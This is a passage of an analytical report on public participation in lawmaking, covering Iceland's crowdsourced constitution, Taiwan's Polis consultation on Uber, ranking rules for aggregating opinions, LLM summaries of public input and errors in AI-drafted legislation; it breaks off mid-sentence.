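Landemore (2020), in *When public participation matters*, compares the council's constitution with the experts' drafts to examine whether public input improved the text as well as changing it. She calls the setting a "quasi-natural experiment" because two very different kinds of author wrote texts for the same country within a year, after the same crisis, without a researcher arranging it. She concludes that on some crucial aspects the council's text was "marginally but significantly better". In earlier work on religious rights, which Hudson summarises, she found the council's version slightly more liberal and attributed this to the open process. Two of Hudson's matches fit that explanation. One proposal led the council to move the religion articles into the chapter on rights and protect a wider range of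 organisations, and another led it to drop the government's protection of religious groups.

The comparison is not a real experiment, though. The council could read the experts' drafts and keep what it liked, so it would have had an advantage even without public comments. Its members also differed from the experts in number, background and mandate, and the comparison does not separate the effect of public comments from the effect of electing the drafters. "Better" is also partly a political judgement, since a reader who wants a strong national church will not count a more liberal religion clause as an improvement. Landemore's conclusion is plausible for an elected lay council that consults the public, but much less secure for online consultation alone.

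The online debate was thin. Of the 311 discussion threads, 145 had at most two comments and only 24 had ten or more. The three longest threads, which concerned the national church, Iceland's identity as a Christian nation, and housing, were livelier. In each, at least 95% of the comments replied to something already said, and about four in ten contained an argument. Disagreement was about two to three and a half times as common as agreement.

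One score for the quality of deliberation rises with the number of comments per participant and the share of comments that reply to others. The thread on the national church scored 3.39, the one on housing 2.09 and the one on the Christian nation 1.49. But the church thread also had the highest share of personal attacks, at 24%. The score seems to measure how much people went back and forth, which is only part of good deliberation. The longest threads are also unrepresentative, because on most subjects the council received one person's case with hardly any reply and had to judge its merits alone.

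### The referendum and the lawyers' review

Parliament took more than a year to put the draft to the public. In March 2012 it recalled the council for four days to answer questions, and members shortened the article on elections by a third. In an advisory referendum on 20 October 2012, 67% of valid votes were in favour of having the council's proposals "form the basis" of a bill for a new constitution. Some accounts give 64% because they include blank and spoiled papers in the total. Turnout was 49%.

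People immediately disagreed about the word "basis" in the referendum question. Supporters thought that voters had approved the text and that parliament could make only technical corrections, while opponents thought that parliament could use the text as a starting point for whatever it liked. Björg Thorarensen, an Icelandic law professor, argues that an advisory vote could not take away members' constitutional right to decide freely, and that the draft needed more work in any case. She is right about the law, but parliament had chosen the wording of the question and could have told voters beforehand which kinds of change a yes vote would permit.

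Meanwhile, a group of lawyers revised the draft for parliament. Gylfason and Meuwese say that their instructions allowed changes of wording but none of substance. Three of their edits show how hard it is to apply that distinction:

- **The word for "everyone".** Icelandic has masculine, feminine and neuter forms of "all". The 1944 constitution used the masculine "allir", and the council had replaced it with the neuter "öll" to express equality. The lawyers restored "allir" throughout. If both words cover the same people, nobody's legal rights changed, so a lawyer could reasonably call the edit technical. The council had chosen the word for its meaning, however, and the edit removed that meaning.
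- **Natural resources.** In Verfassungsblog's *Iceland* (2016), Gylfason alleges that the lawyers turned this clause around by 180 degrees to suit the owners of fishing quotas. If so, the edit was plainly substantive. But he was defending his own council's work, and the article quotes neither version of the clause.
- **The national church.** The council's draft said only that the law may determine how the state church is organised. In a separate referendum question, 57% of valid votes favoured a provision on the national church, and the lawyers added one. This was a change of substance with a good reason, since voters had asked for it.

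The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Gylfason and Meuwese accept that the council cut a third of the election article without altering its substance, yet they object to a change to a single word, the one for "everyone". Reviewers can better judge an edit by asking whether it changes anyone's rights, duties or powers, and then whether it undoes a choice the original drafters made deliberately. Answering the second question requires a record of what the drafters chose and why. Reviewers should therefore list every edit, including those they consider technical, so that other people can challenge that label.

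Parliament also asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion. The commission's *Draft Opinion on the Draft New Constitution of Iceland* (2013) welcomed the wider range of rights but found most of the new social, economic and environmental rights too general to show what anyone could claim. It warned that people might take them as promises of high living standards. The commission's final conclusions, in *Iceland* (2013), add that many provisions were too vague, that the relations between parliament, government and president were complicated and inconsistent, and that there was a risk of political deadlock.

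The rights provisions were also the ones the public influenced most. Proposals that are easy to add may be easy to leave vague, but nobody has tested whether the clauses from the public were vaguer than the others. The commission reviewed the bill after the lawyers had revised it, so we can't tell whether its criticisms apply to the council's draft without comparing the two versions. The commission had little time and worked from an English translation with only excerpts of the explanatory notes, so it could not judge whether the full notes would have clarified the vague passages.

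### How the draft failed, and where it stands

Under the 1944 constitution, two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election in between. By early 2013, 32 of the 63 members had declared their support for the bill in writing, but opponents filibustered, and parliament adjourned in March without a vote. The parties that had opposed the bill won the April election. Thorarensen also blames the governing parties for taking no position on the draft's substance when they received it and then leaving parliament only about four months to examine it.

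Later governments tried smaller changes. A committee worked for three years on amendments that failed in 2016. The next attempt produced four draft bills. *Council of Europe reviews Iceland's draft constitutional amendments* (Ćirić, 2020) reports that the Venice Commission had given an opinion on them by October 2020. In 2024 nordics.info described the effort as unfinished, with further amendments in preparation and no broad agreement on any of them. By then the council's constitution had still not come into force.

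Hudson suspects that the absence of parties from Iceland's council both increased the public's influence and contributed to the draft's failure. Council members had no party programme to follow and good reason to listen to the public, but no party in parliament then had a stake in the result. In *The Veil of Participation* (2021), Hudson compares Iceland with South Africa and Brazil and argues that strong parties leave little room for public input. More than 1.5 million South Africans took part in some way in making the 1996 constitution, but he found that their contributions had a negligible effect on the text, which two strong parties had negotiated. In such cases, he argues, participation acts as a veil, giving the constitution popular legitimacy and drawing attention away from the bargaining that decided its content. He leaves open whether anyone intends this.

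This description doesn't fit Iceland's council well, because the council debated in public and used some of the input it received. It fits the lawyers' review better, because a small group changed the text after the public had contributed and voted. A source record that contains only submissions can become part of the veil, because an archive of a million comments looks impressive but can't show whether any drafter acted on them.

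### What the source record should contain

Before drafting starts, the convener should save any earlier drafts, the background reports and a short statement of what the drafters already intend to do. Otherwise nobody can later distinguish the public's influence from ideas the drafters already had. The other items build up during the work and supply the evidence for a trace table, which links each agreed point to a clause. However, each of these items also exposes somebody.

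| What to save | Why it would help, judging by Iceland | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, with a number and channel for each contribution | Counts of formal proposals run from 311 to about 370 | Contributions reveal political and religious views, and a search for a phrase may identify the writer |
| Time stamps for input, meetings and drafts | The order of events made Hudson's matching possible | Exact times can link an unnamed post to a known account, so the public copy should give only the date |
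| Successive drafts, including the exact text voted on and any later polish | Readers need both versions to judge the lawyers' edits | Low, but tracked changes and margin notes may expose junior staff |
| Votes on each article | The final 25–0 vote gives no sign of disagreement over single articles | Elected members can vote by name; for people drawn by lot, totals are safer |
| Dissent, in the dissenters' own words | Council members disagreed about the president's powers and about how far to anticipate parliament's objections | In a small group an unusual view identifies its holder, so dissenters should approve the published wording |
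| Reasons for rejection | For the 282 proposals without a match, it is hard to tell which the council rejected, overlooked or already agreed with | A reply may repeat personal details from the proposal, so it should address only the idea |

Iceland's website required people to post under their real names. This discouraged abuse to some extent, but also created a lasting public record of who held which opinions. Hudson kept the council members he interviewed anonymous, but his appendix names the people behind the 29 successful proposals. He broke no confidence, since they had posted openly, but someone who joined a public debate in 2011 may not have expected to appear in a research table years later.

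A convener can reduce this problem by keeping two copies of the record. The public copy would replace individuals' names with numbers, and an independent archive would hold the names for courts and auditors until the period for legal challenges ends. Both copies should name organisations, because readers need to know when a clause began as an interest group's request.

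## Condensing many opinions into points to be drafted

Iceland's council received 311 formal proposals, few enough for its members to read. When a consultation attracts tens of thousands of replies, they must first be condensed into a list of points for the drafter to work from. A view left off the list has little chance of reaching the rule, and the drafter has to decide what any vaguely worded point means. Choosing how to condense the replies is therefore a decision about the rule, although it usually looks technical.

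Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber is a good case to study because the votes, the comments and a transcript of the main meeting survive.

### The Uber survey

vTaiwan is a consultation process that Taiwan's government set up with volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, after the Sunflower Movement protests of 2014. Its Uber case used Polis, an open-source survey platform. Participants see one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. The question was whether UberX, which used private cars, had to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms. Voting ran from 15 July to 14 August 2015.

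Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* reports 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. vTaiwan claims more than 4,000 participants, and *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports an average of 10.57 votes each. These figures would be consistent if the lower headcount excluded people who voted only a few times, since 47,539 votes at 10.57 per person implies about 4,500 people. On either count, the average participant voted on less than a seventh of the comments.

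Two weeks before voting opened, a moderator entered ten comments. Three of them said that Uber cars should be clearly marked, that Uber drivers should have insurance, and that Uber should pay tax where it operates. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run the consultation and later became a government minister, said the consensus was that Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration and provide insurance statements. So the organisers had written a rough version of each point before the public took part.

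That doesn't prove they steered the result. Participants could vote the comments down, and several wrote their own about insurance. Organisers' statements also tend to meet more opposition than other people's. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements. About 70% of these won majority agreement, compared with 84% of the participants' statements that moderators had approved. But opening statements have the longest time to collect votes, and participants can vote only on points that someone has posted.

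Moderators also removed and reworded comments. On the second day of the Uber survey they deleted four, including long complaints that the ministry had ordered Uber to stop and then let it carry on. Moats and Tseng think a moderator probably wrote the shorter replacement, which said that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens "do not have to express their opinions on this matter". The replacement ended with more negative votes than any other comment. Someone who wanted Uber suspended but was glad to be consulted had to accept or reject both claims together, so the vote is a poor measure of support for the original complaint.

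In Gelauff's data, Polis moderators rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, and the software doesn't tell people what happened to theirs. Rejected statements that had already collected votes drew more passes than others but not clearly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly remove unclear statements rather than simply suppressing unpopular ones.

### How Polis groups voters and ranks statements

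Polis turns the votes into a ranking in four steps:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces the table to a flat map by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. People who voted alike end up close together.
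3. It divides the map into groups by k-means clustering. The software places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats. It considers between two and five groups.
4. It scores each statement by how far every group agrees with it.

Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and that this way of clustering is not obviously right for helping people deliberate.

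The score in the last step starts with an estimate for each group: the number of agreements plus 1, divided by the number of votes plus 2. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, the added numbers make the estimate one-half when a group has not voted at all. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Suppose that 100 people in one group and 50 in another vote on two statements:

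| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 73% | 81/102 × 31/52 = 0.47 |
| B | 95 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 77% | 96/102 × 21/52 = 0.38 |

B has more supporters, but A has the higher score because the formula multiplies support across groups, so low support in any one group brings the score down. The formula doesn't account for group size, so the group of 50 has as much influence on the result as the group of 100. If A asks for compulsory passenger insurance and B for a new licence for Uber, the choice between ranking by number of supporters and ranking by score determines which clause the drafter writes first.

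vTaiwan also used a stricter test. In a transcript on SayIt, Tang explains that with two groups, a statement needed support equal to the whole of the larger group plus half of the smaller. In the example that means 125 of the 150 voters, or 83%, and both statements fail. Three defensible rules have now given three answers: B, A and neither.

The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it treated all 150 people as one group, B would win by 0.76 to 0.73. Polis always chooses at least two groups, but the number can change a good deal. It found four groups on the first day of Uber voting, three on the second and two from the third day on. Each calculation starts from the previous one, so the outcome partly reflects the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the number Polis had reported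 in 70 of 112 conversations and was higher in most of the others. Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are better. But outsiders can't reproduce the original groups from the data Polis exports, so they can't fully check a ranking based on those groups.

Polis's developers described the two Uber groups as for and against the company. Moats and Tseng found this too simple, because many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the service and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance. They suspect that showing people two camps hardened the division. The split came slightly before the comments turned into an argument about Uber's merits, but they accept they can't tell which caused which. Their own map used only positive votes, so it may understate how divided people were.

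The software also has influence because it chooses which statement each person sees next. In 2018, Polis introduced a formula that gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal one that everyone rejected. Gelauff found that a bug disabled the formula from March 2025 to July 2026. The Uber survey predated the formula and gave every statement equal priority. A convener who uses Polis should record the version, because two surveys with the same questions could have shown people quite different statements.

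### What other selection rules would pick

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* treats the choice of comments as the election of a committee, with the comments as candidates. Choosing the comments with the most agreements can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% agree with another, every comment on the final list comes from the first set.

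Economists and computer scientists have devised many rules to avoid this. Suppose 100 people vote on seven statements and the list has room for three. Sixty agree with three pro-Uber statements, and the other forty agree with three pro-taxi statements. The seventh is a mild statement about safety, which 35 of the sixty and 23 of the forty agree with.

| Rule | What it rewards | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
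| Approval voting | The total number of agreements | All three pro-Uber statements |
| Chamberlin–Courant | The number of people who agree with at least one selected statement | One statement from each side, and any third |
| Proportional approval voting | Agreements, but a person's second counts half and their third a third | Two pro-Uber statements and one pro-taxi |
| Polis's score | Agreement within every group | The safety statement, far ahead of the rest |

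An interactive web page, *UberX 自用車載客* (roughly, "UberX: private cars carrying passengers"), applies eleven such rules to the 197 comments it holds from the real survey. For each selection, it shows popularity (the total number of agreements) and inclusion (the share of participants who agree with at least one selected comment). In the example above, approval voting gets the highest popularity but only 60% inclusion.

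The safety statement is the easiest for everyone to accept, but it may give a drafter very little to work with. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a statement can win wide approval but be less relevant to the dispute, so a good method should also consider how much the subject matters to people. Participants may also prefer the other rules. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a committee-style method than by the one from Polis. This is useful evidence about fairness, but people can feel represented by a summary without its points being clear enough to turn into law.

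At the vTaiwan meeting on 27 August 2015, people selected different points from the same Uber data. According to the transcript on archive.tw, the host showed six joint recommendations from the survey and admitted some of them conflicted. One was for fair regulation that did not protect vested interests, and another was for stricter controls than ordinary services face. Uber's managers presented results they had chosen themselves and said 80–90% of people in both groups wanted new regulations. A legal research institute's slide reduced the matter to three requirements, which it presented as the American approach: official oversight, tax, and registration with insurance and public disclosure.

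Uber's selection pointed towards a new law for ride-sharing, while the institute's requirements could fit within the existing taxi rules. The institute's list also closely matches what Tang later called the consensus. The votes may have led to the same conclusions, but the six recommendations had been broader and less tidy.

### What the ministry took up and what it decided itself

Officials, Uber, taxi companies and academics attended the meeting, which vTaiwan streamed live. According to the transcript, nearly 200 people were watching online, though Tang has put total attendance at 1,875. The transport ministry argued that Uber set the fares, trained the drivers and sent them to customers, so it was running a taxi business. The ministry also confirmed that an earlier change to the taxi regulations had been based on its own reading of Uber's legal status, without an investigation. In the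 survey, people could vote on whether Uber was a technology company or a transport company, but the ministry had already decided.

The courts were considering the same question. In November 2015 one court ruled that the ministry could not ban Uber outright, but a higher court reversed the ruling in February 2016, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017).

Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* describes what the companies offered at the meeting. Uber would encourage drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and would review its insurance with the minister. Taiwan's largest taxi company promised better service in exchange for fares that could rise with demand. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus, with looser taxi rules to follow from July. The resulting system mixed the public's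 points with decisions from elsewhere:

| Part of the rules | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Tax, registration and insurance | The survey, though taxi firms already had to meet such requirements |
| App-based taxis that need not be yellow | The 2015 consultation, according to Tang |
| Higher fares at busy times | A taxi company's request at the meeting |
| No fares below the taxi meter | The government; Tang said in 2019 that "we didn't go into" discounts |
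| A cap on the number of taxis | Existing policy, which the ministry kept |

The ban on lower fares protected taxi drivers, who may not offer discounts, and removed one of Uber's main attractions. Anyone who knew only that the government had "ratified the consensus" would probably assume that the public had asked for the ban.

The agreement did not settle the dispute. In December 2016 the legislature approved a new restriction that disappointed Uber (Fortune, *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan*, 2016). The government suspended the service from February to April 2017 and fined the company $10.57 million, according to *Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (Chen, Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2019). Uber came back by working with car-rental companies, which every driver then had to join.

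In 2019 the ministry proposed to close that route with a new article, 103-1, which would set a minimum hire of one hour for rental cars. In SayIt's *Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019), a transcript of Tang's talks with Uber managers, Jain says that 95% of the rental drivers' trips were shorter. Neither the agreed points of 2015 nor the companies' promises had included a minimum hire. The ministry wrote the rule itself, then asked for comments and received more than 7,000. Tang assured Uber that the ministry had considered them.

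Part of the confusion came from the explanatory note, which Uber's lawyers thought could mean that cars had to return to a garage after each trip. Tang said that the clause itself didn't require this, but conceded that the explanation was "a bit ambiguous". Governments now use AI to draft notes like this one, and an unclear sentence in a note can worry thousands of people even when the legal text is sound.

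Uber objected to the process as well as the rule. It wrote in *A Failure In Due Process* that a vice minister had told it on 9 April that its model was legal. It warned of harm to 10,000 drivers and more than 200 rental businesses, and complained that the ministry had no clear plan for moving them to taxi licences. Uber had a lot of money at stake, but Tang accepted that the drivers and rental firms needed a transition. Uber eventually entered the taxi system, as the ministry had wanted since before the survey, and Tang later described it as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the meter.

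vTaiwan reports that by February 2018 it had handled 26 cases, and that 80% had led to "some decisive government action". That phrase is as elastic as the French counts of adopted proposals, and the Uber case would pass on almost any reading. It is less clear what vTaiwan does now. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, present field insights from it, and Gelauff lists a Taiwanese version of Polis that dates from 2023, but neither establishes that vTaiwan still has a role in lawmaking in late 2026.

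### Summaries written by a language model

Polis counts votes on statements without analyzing what the statements mean. An LLM can work from free text, so participants can explain their views in their own words without splitting them into single sentences. But there is no published formula for what an LLM keeps, so researchers have to infer this from the results.

The largest test so far is DeliberationBank, a dataset that *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced in October 2025. The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, and collected 300 written opinions on each from people in the United States, 3,000 in all. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries from sets of different sizes. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own and rated a summary on four criteria:

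- representativeness, or how well it captured their opinion
- informativeness, or how much varied detail it gave
- neutrality
- policy approval, or how suitable it seemed as a basis for decisions

The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made a modest difference. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs fail to make use of larger sets. But 100 people may already have raised most of the arguments, in which case a good summary of 300 opinions would look much the same. If the model is losing material, a convener could summarise in batches of 100 and combine the results, although a rare view could then be dropped in either round of condensing.

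To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs help start conversations about race. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest on average. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers picked groups of the same size at random.

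The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models' overall scores. Using a better model is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself, although the tested models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better. The scoring model is a greater source of uncertainty, because its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The general-purpose LLMs the researchers tried as judges did much worse, but the scoring model could itself have trouble recognising an unusual opinion in a summary. The random groups don't rule this out, because they contain mostly ordinary opinions. The result is good evidence that minority views need a separate check, but weaker evidence of how much summaries lose.

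A summary that includes dissent may still understate how much people disagreed at first. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,734 people in the UK that tested the Habermas Machine, an LLM that Google DeepMind trained to write statements that a divided group could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the revised versions included the minority's criticisms. People's opinions still moved more towards the majority's position than the minority's. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a drafter who reads only the final statement would see more agreement than the participants started with.

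### Consult and the water review

With Consult, the British government's sorting tool, an LLM proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the LLM then assigns each response to the themes that fit. The government says that, for a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours on checks.

That is less than half a penny per response, and a team of people would have needed weeks or months. But the experts' 22 hours of checking works out to about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so they can't have read them all. At a minute each, they could have read about 1,300, so the value of the check depends heavily on which ones they chose.

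The government has evaluated Consult by comparing its work with that of human coders, who normally read and label replies. In an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the government found the results very similar. This is useful evidence that the tool can apply a list of themes much as officials would, and that it saves time without sorting replies carelessly, but it leaves several other questions open.

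A tool can agree with human reviewers on most responses and still miss a rare view. Suppose that 100 of the 50,000 responses raise a problem with private wells. A tool that missed all 100 would still be right about that theme in 99.8% of cases. A random check of 1,300 responses would include only two or three of them, which is easy to overlook. Evaluators should therefore report, for each theme, the percentage of responses identified by people that the tool also identified. Checkers should also spend some time on responses that the tool placed under no theme.

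Human coders are an imperfect standard for judging the model because they often disagree with one another. Coders and a model working from the same list of themes can also agree perfectly even if the list is poor. The number of responses under a theme is a weak measure of public support because participants select themselves, and campaigns can mass-produce comments or plant instructions for the model in them.

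The biggest limitation for rule-making is that sorting responses into themes doesn't identify the points to be drafted. A "water bills" theme might include people who want lower bills, people who would pay more for cleaner rivers, and people who want help for poor households. Even if a tool sorted all of those responses correctly, the drafter might still not know what to write. Somebody has to turn the theme into separate propositions and find out who supports each, and a test of the sorting doesn't measure how well they did that.

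### Writing points that a drafter can use

Four comments from the Uber survey show how much a short summary can leave out. All four would fit under "Uber should have insurance", and the first came from the moderator.

| Comment | Who must insure | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| "I think Uber drivers should be covered by insurance" | Not stated | Drivers |
| "Uber cars should take out insurance for their passengers" | Unclear | Passengers |
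| "I think every Uber driver should take insurance for its passengers" | Each driver | Passengers |
| "I dont feel safe if Uber company does not take out insurnce for passengers" | The company | Passengers |

A drafter has to choose among these to write the clause. The question also came up at the August meeting, where a participant repeatedly asked Uber which insurer backed its promised NT$20 million in cover, and Uber had not brought the policy. A minister then asked whether passengers would have to file claims abroad. So the agreed point left out what people were arguing about.

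Quoting participants preserves such differences, but a hundred quotations are as hard to draft from as a hundred comments, and a single quotation gives too much weight to one person's phrasing. A paraphrase can combine several comments, but it can also add a claim, as the moderator's version of the complaints about the ministry probably did. The best arrangement is a one-sentence paraphrase with a few quotations beneath it, including at least one that the paraphrase fits badly. For insurance, the paraphrase might read "Passengers must have insurance cover", with a note that participants did not settle who should pay.

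The convener should choose between majority support and cross-group agreement as the test for including a point before seeing the results, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the test that favours a preferred clause. Cross-group agreement suits rules that need cooperation from both sides, such as taxi firms and Uber. It works less well where one group benefits from the present situation, because that group can block a point by withholding its support. The synthesis should give the figures for each group as well as the overall percentage, so readers can apply a different test and see whether the list changes.

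The list should have separate entries for dissent. A drafter learns nothing from "some participants disagreed", but might consider an exception or a transition period after reading "20 of 50 in the smaller group agreed; most of the others feared higher fares". Views that only a few people hold, even those that score badly under every formula, should stay on the list if they identify a group that the rule would affect differently. An LLM can help look for these views if officials ask it for opinions that do not fit the main points, in a separate run from the one that writes the summary.

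Finally, every point should list the numbers of the contributions behind it, and every contribution should be marked with the number of the point it went into, or with a note that it went into none. Readers can use the links from points to contributions to check whether anyone actually said what is in the summary, but they need the links from contributions to points to see what was left out. In Taiwan, the four deleted comments would have been marked as left out.

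## Writing the legal text with AI, and the errors that enter

In an invented example, a citizens' assembly agrees that large landlords must repair reported damp within 14 days. The ministry gives this recommendation to an LLM to draft as a clause, and the LLM produces: "An authorised officer may require a large landlord to repair reported damp as soon as practicable."

The draft clause turns the assembly's duty on landlords into a power for officials and drops the deadline, although it reads like housing law and mentions large landlords, repairs and reported damp, as the assembly did. Under the assembly's rule, a tenant who reports damp on 1 March can say on 16 March that the landlord has broken the law. Under the draft, the tenant must first persuade an official to act, and the official may decline. Even after an order, the landlord only has to act as quickly as is practicable.

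Many housing laws work through orders from officials, which is probably why a model would write the clause this way. The wording has some practical merits, since some landlords can't replace a roof in 14 days, and "as soon as practicable" might make them clear a blocked gutter in two days. A human drafter might propose the same change for those reasons, and whoever approves changes could then weigh them. But this draft contains no reason for the change and nothing to show that the wording has changed.

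### Instructions, sources and a first draft

The recommendation is not detailed enough to serve as a drafting instruction. It leaves open how many homes make a landlord "large", whether a text message counts as a report, whether painting over mould is a repair, and what happens if the tenant won't let the builder in. If someone asks a model for a finished clause, it can fill in all of these details without indicating that the recommendation left them open.

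Expert drafters used to deal with such questions before they wrote anything. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the method of Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the postwar period. Members of Congress discussed a policy in outline, then Hussey questioned their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statutory language. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began to demand legislative text before it would work through a bill, so writing could start while the policy was still unsettled. A chatbot that turns an idea into a bill in one step leaves out the questioning. The blog suggests using the model repeatedly, as part of a dialogue.

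For the damp rule, officials could ask the model to list open questions before asking it to draft a clause. Once the right people have answered them, officials can tell the model what is settled, forbid it to add new powers or exceptions, and have it mark anything the assembly left open.

The model also needs the current housing act, the applicable definitions, the drafting office's style manual and the agreed points with any recorded dissent. Without the act, it may produce section numbers from patterns in its training data, which could predate the latest amendment. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, ran a trial of AI-written explanatory notes. Ordinary software extracted the provisions from structured files and the model only wrote the notes, according to Apolitical. The office also preferred models it could host within New Zealand, to protect its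 data.

Good sources and a precise instruction can solve only part of the problem. In January 2026, a group of conservative Republicans in the US House published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with an AI tool called the "Byrd Bot". Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that the group built the tool to generate text that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires provisions in certain budget bills to affect the budget. A clause could meet that requirement and still give the money to the wrong people.

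Repeating the request, as Kent Roe does in South Dakota, can also expose gaps in the instructions. If three of five drafts define a large landlord as one with 100 homes and the other two set the number at 20, the instructions have left the threshold open.

A lawyer then corrects the draft, and someone writes the explanatory note. If a model bases the note on the original instructions, it may write that landlords have 14 days when the clause gives them as long as is practicable. Legislators who read only the note will think the clause follows the assembly's recommendation. It is safer to have the model write the note from the corrected clause and the existing law, without the recommendation. The note would then have to describe an official's power, and anyone comparing it with the recommendation would see the difference.

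### Six kinds of error

Most drafting errors that affect fidelity fall into six groups, and a single sentence can contain errors from several of them. The ministry's clause, for example, adds a power, weakens a duty and omits a deadline.

| Error | How it could look in the damp rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted point | "A large landlord must repair reported damp." | No fixed date on which the landlord is late |
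| Added power or exception | "… within 14 days, unless an authorised officer allows longer." | An official can extend a deadline that the assembly set without exceptions |
| Changed force | "An authorised officer may require a large landlord to repair reported damp within 14 days." | The landlord's "must" has become an official's "may" |
| Changed scope | "A landlord must repair reported damp within 14 days." | The rule also covers someone who lets out one spare flat |
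| Wrong definition or cross-reference | "'Large landlord' has the meaning given in section 12", but section 12 covers only owners of large buildings | A company with 500 scattered flats escapes |
| Invented source | A note citing a court judgment in favour of 14-day limits that no court ever gave | Legislators think the deadline is legally safe |

An invented source is usually the easiest error to catch, because a clerk can look it up. People don't always check, and the US health department has published false citations. Congressional staff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that their AI tools occasionally invent bills.

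Wrong cross-references are harder to find, since the section they cite may well exist. The Next Web reports that Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the US House's drafting office, told Politico that incorrect references were a sure way to introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system". Errors in definitions can be just as hard to notice. A person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

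Changes of force and scope are the most dangerous errors because the altered rule is still valid law, so only someone who knows what the participants agreed can tell that it is wrong. Even a count of the agreed points that appear in the draft could wrongly include the ministry's clause, since it does deal with damp.

Wade Ballou, who led the House drafting office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico an example from tax law. A bill can provide money through a credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and Ballou expects AI to miss the differences, as The Next Web recounts. Suppose that Congress wants to give households $1,000 towards insulation, and a family pays 22% tax on its last dollars of income:

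- A credit takes $1,000 off the family's tax bill.
- A deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves it $220.
- An exclusion leaves $1,000 of income out of the calculation, which also saves $220.
- A grant pays $1,000 even to a family that owes no tax, which would get nothing from an ordinary credit.

A sponsor who asks for "$1,000 of help with insulation" hasn't chosen among these. The model may well pick the wrong one, but a human drafter given the same instruction would also have to guess unless they asked the sponsor.

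### When AI writes and a lawyer corrects

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, Ballou's old office, drafts bills for members of the US House and has become the best-known example of AI creating extra work for lawyers. Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico that the office spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch. The Next Web points out that this comparison comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology. Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, and four congressional staffers told him that AI use was becoming routine.

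There are good reasons to believe this impression, even though it is one person's and not a measurement. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* says Politico's sources also reported that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply. A lawyer who finds "credit" in such a draft may have to ask whether the member wanted a credit, and the staffer may not know. They then have the conversation that Hussey would have had at the start, but they have to work around several pages of existing text. The problem is also older than chatbots. Warren Burke, the current head of the office, told Congress in March 2026 that text from outsiders often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

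The office was already busy. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) reports that it drafted 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three for every one that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. That is about 760 documents for each of its 68 attorneys, or roughly three every two working days. The office has since grown to 78 attorneys, but 58% of them have less than ten years' service. The experts who correct difficult drafts also have to train new colleagues, which Burke calls a "training bottleneck".

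Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests, and it is tempting to attribute this to AI. Burke's later figures make that doubtful:

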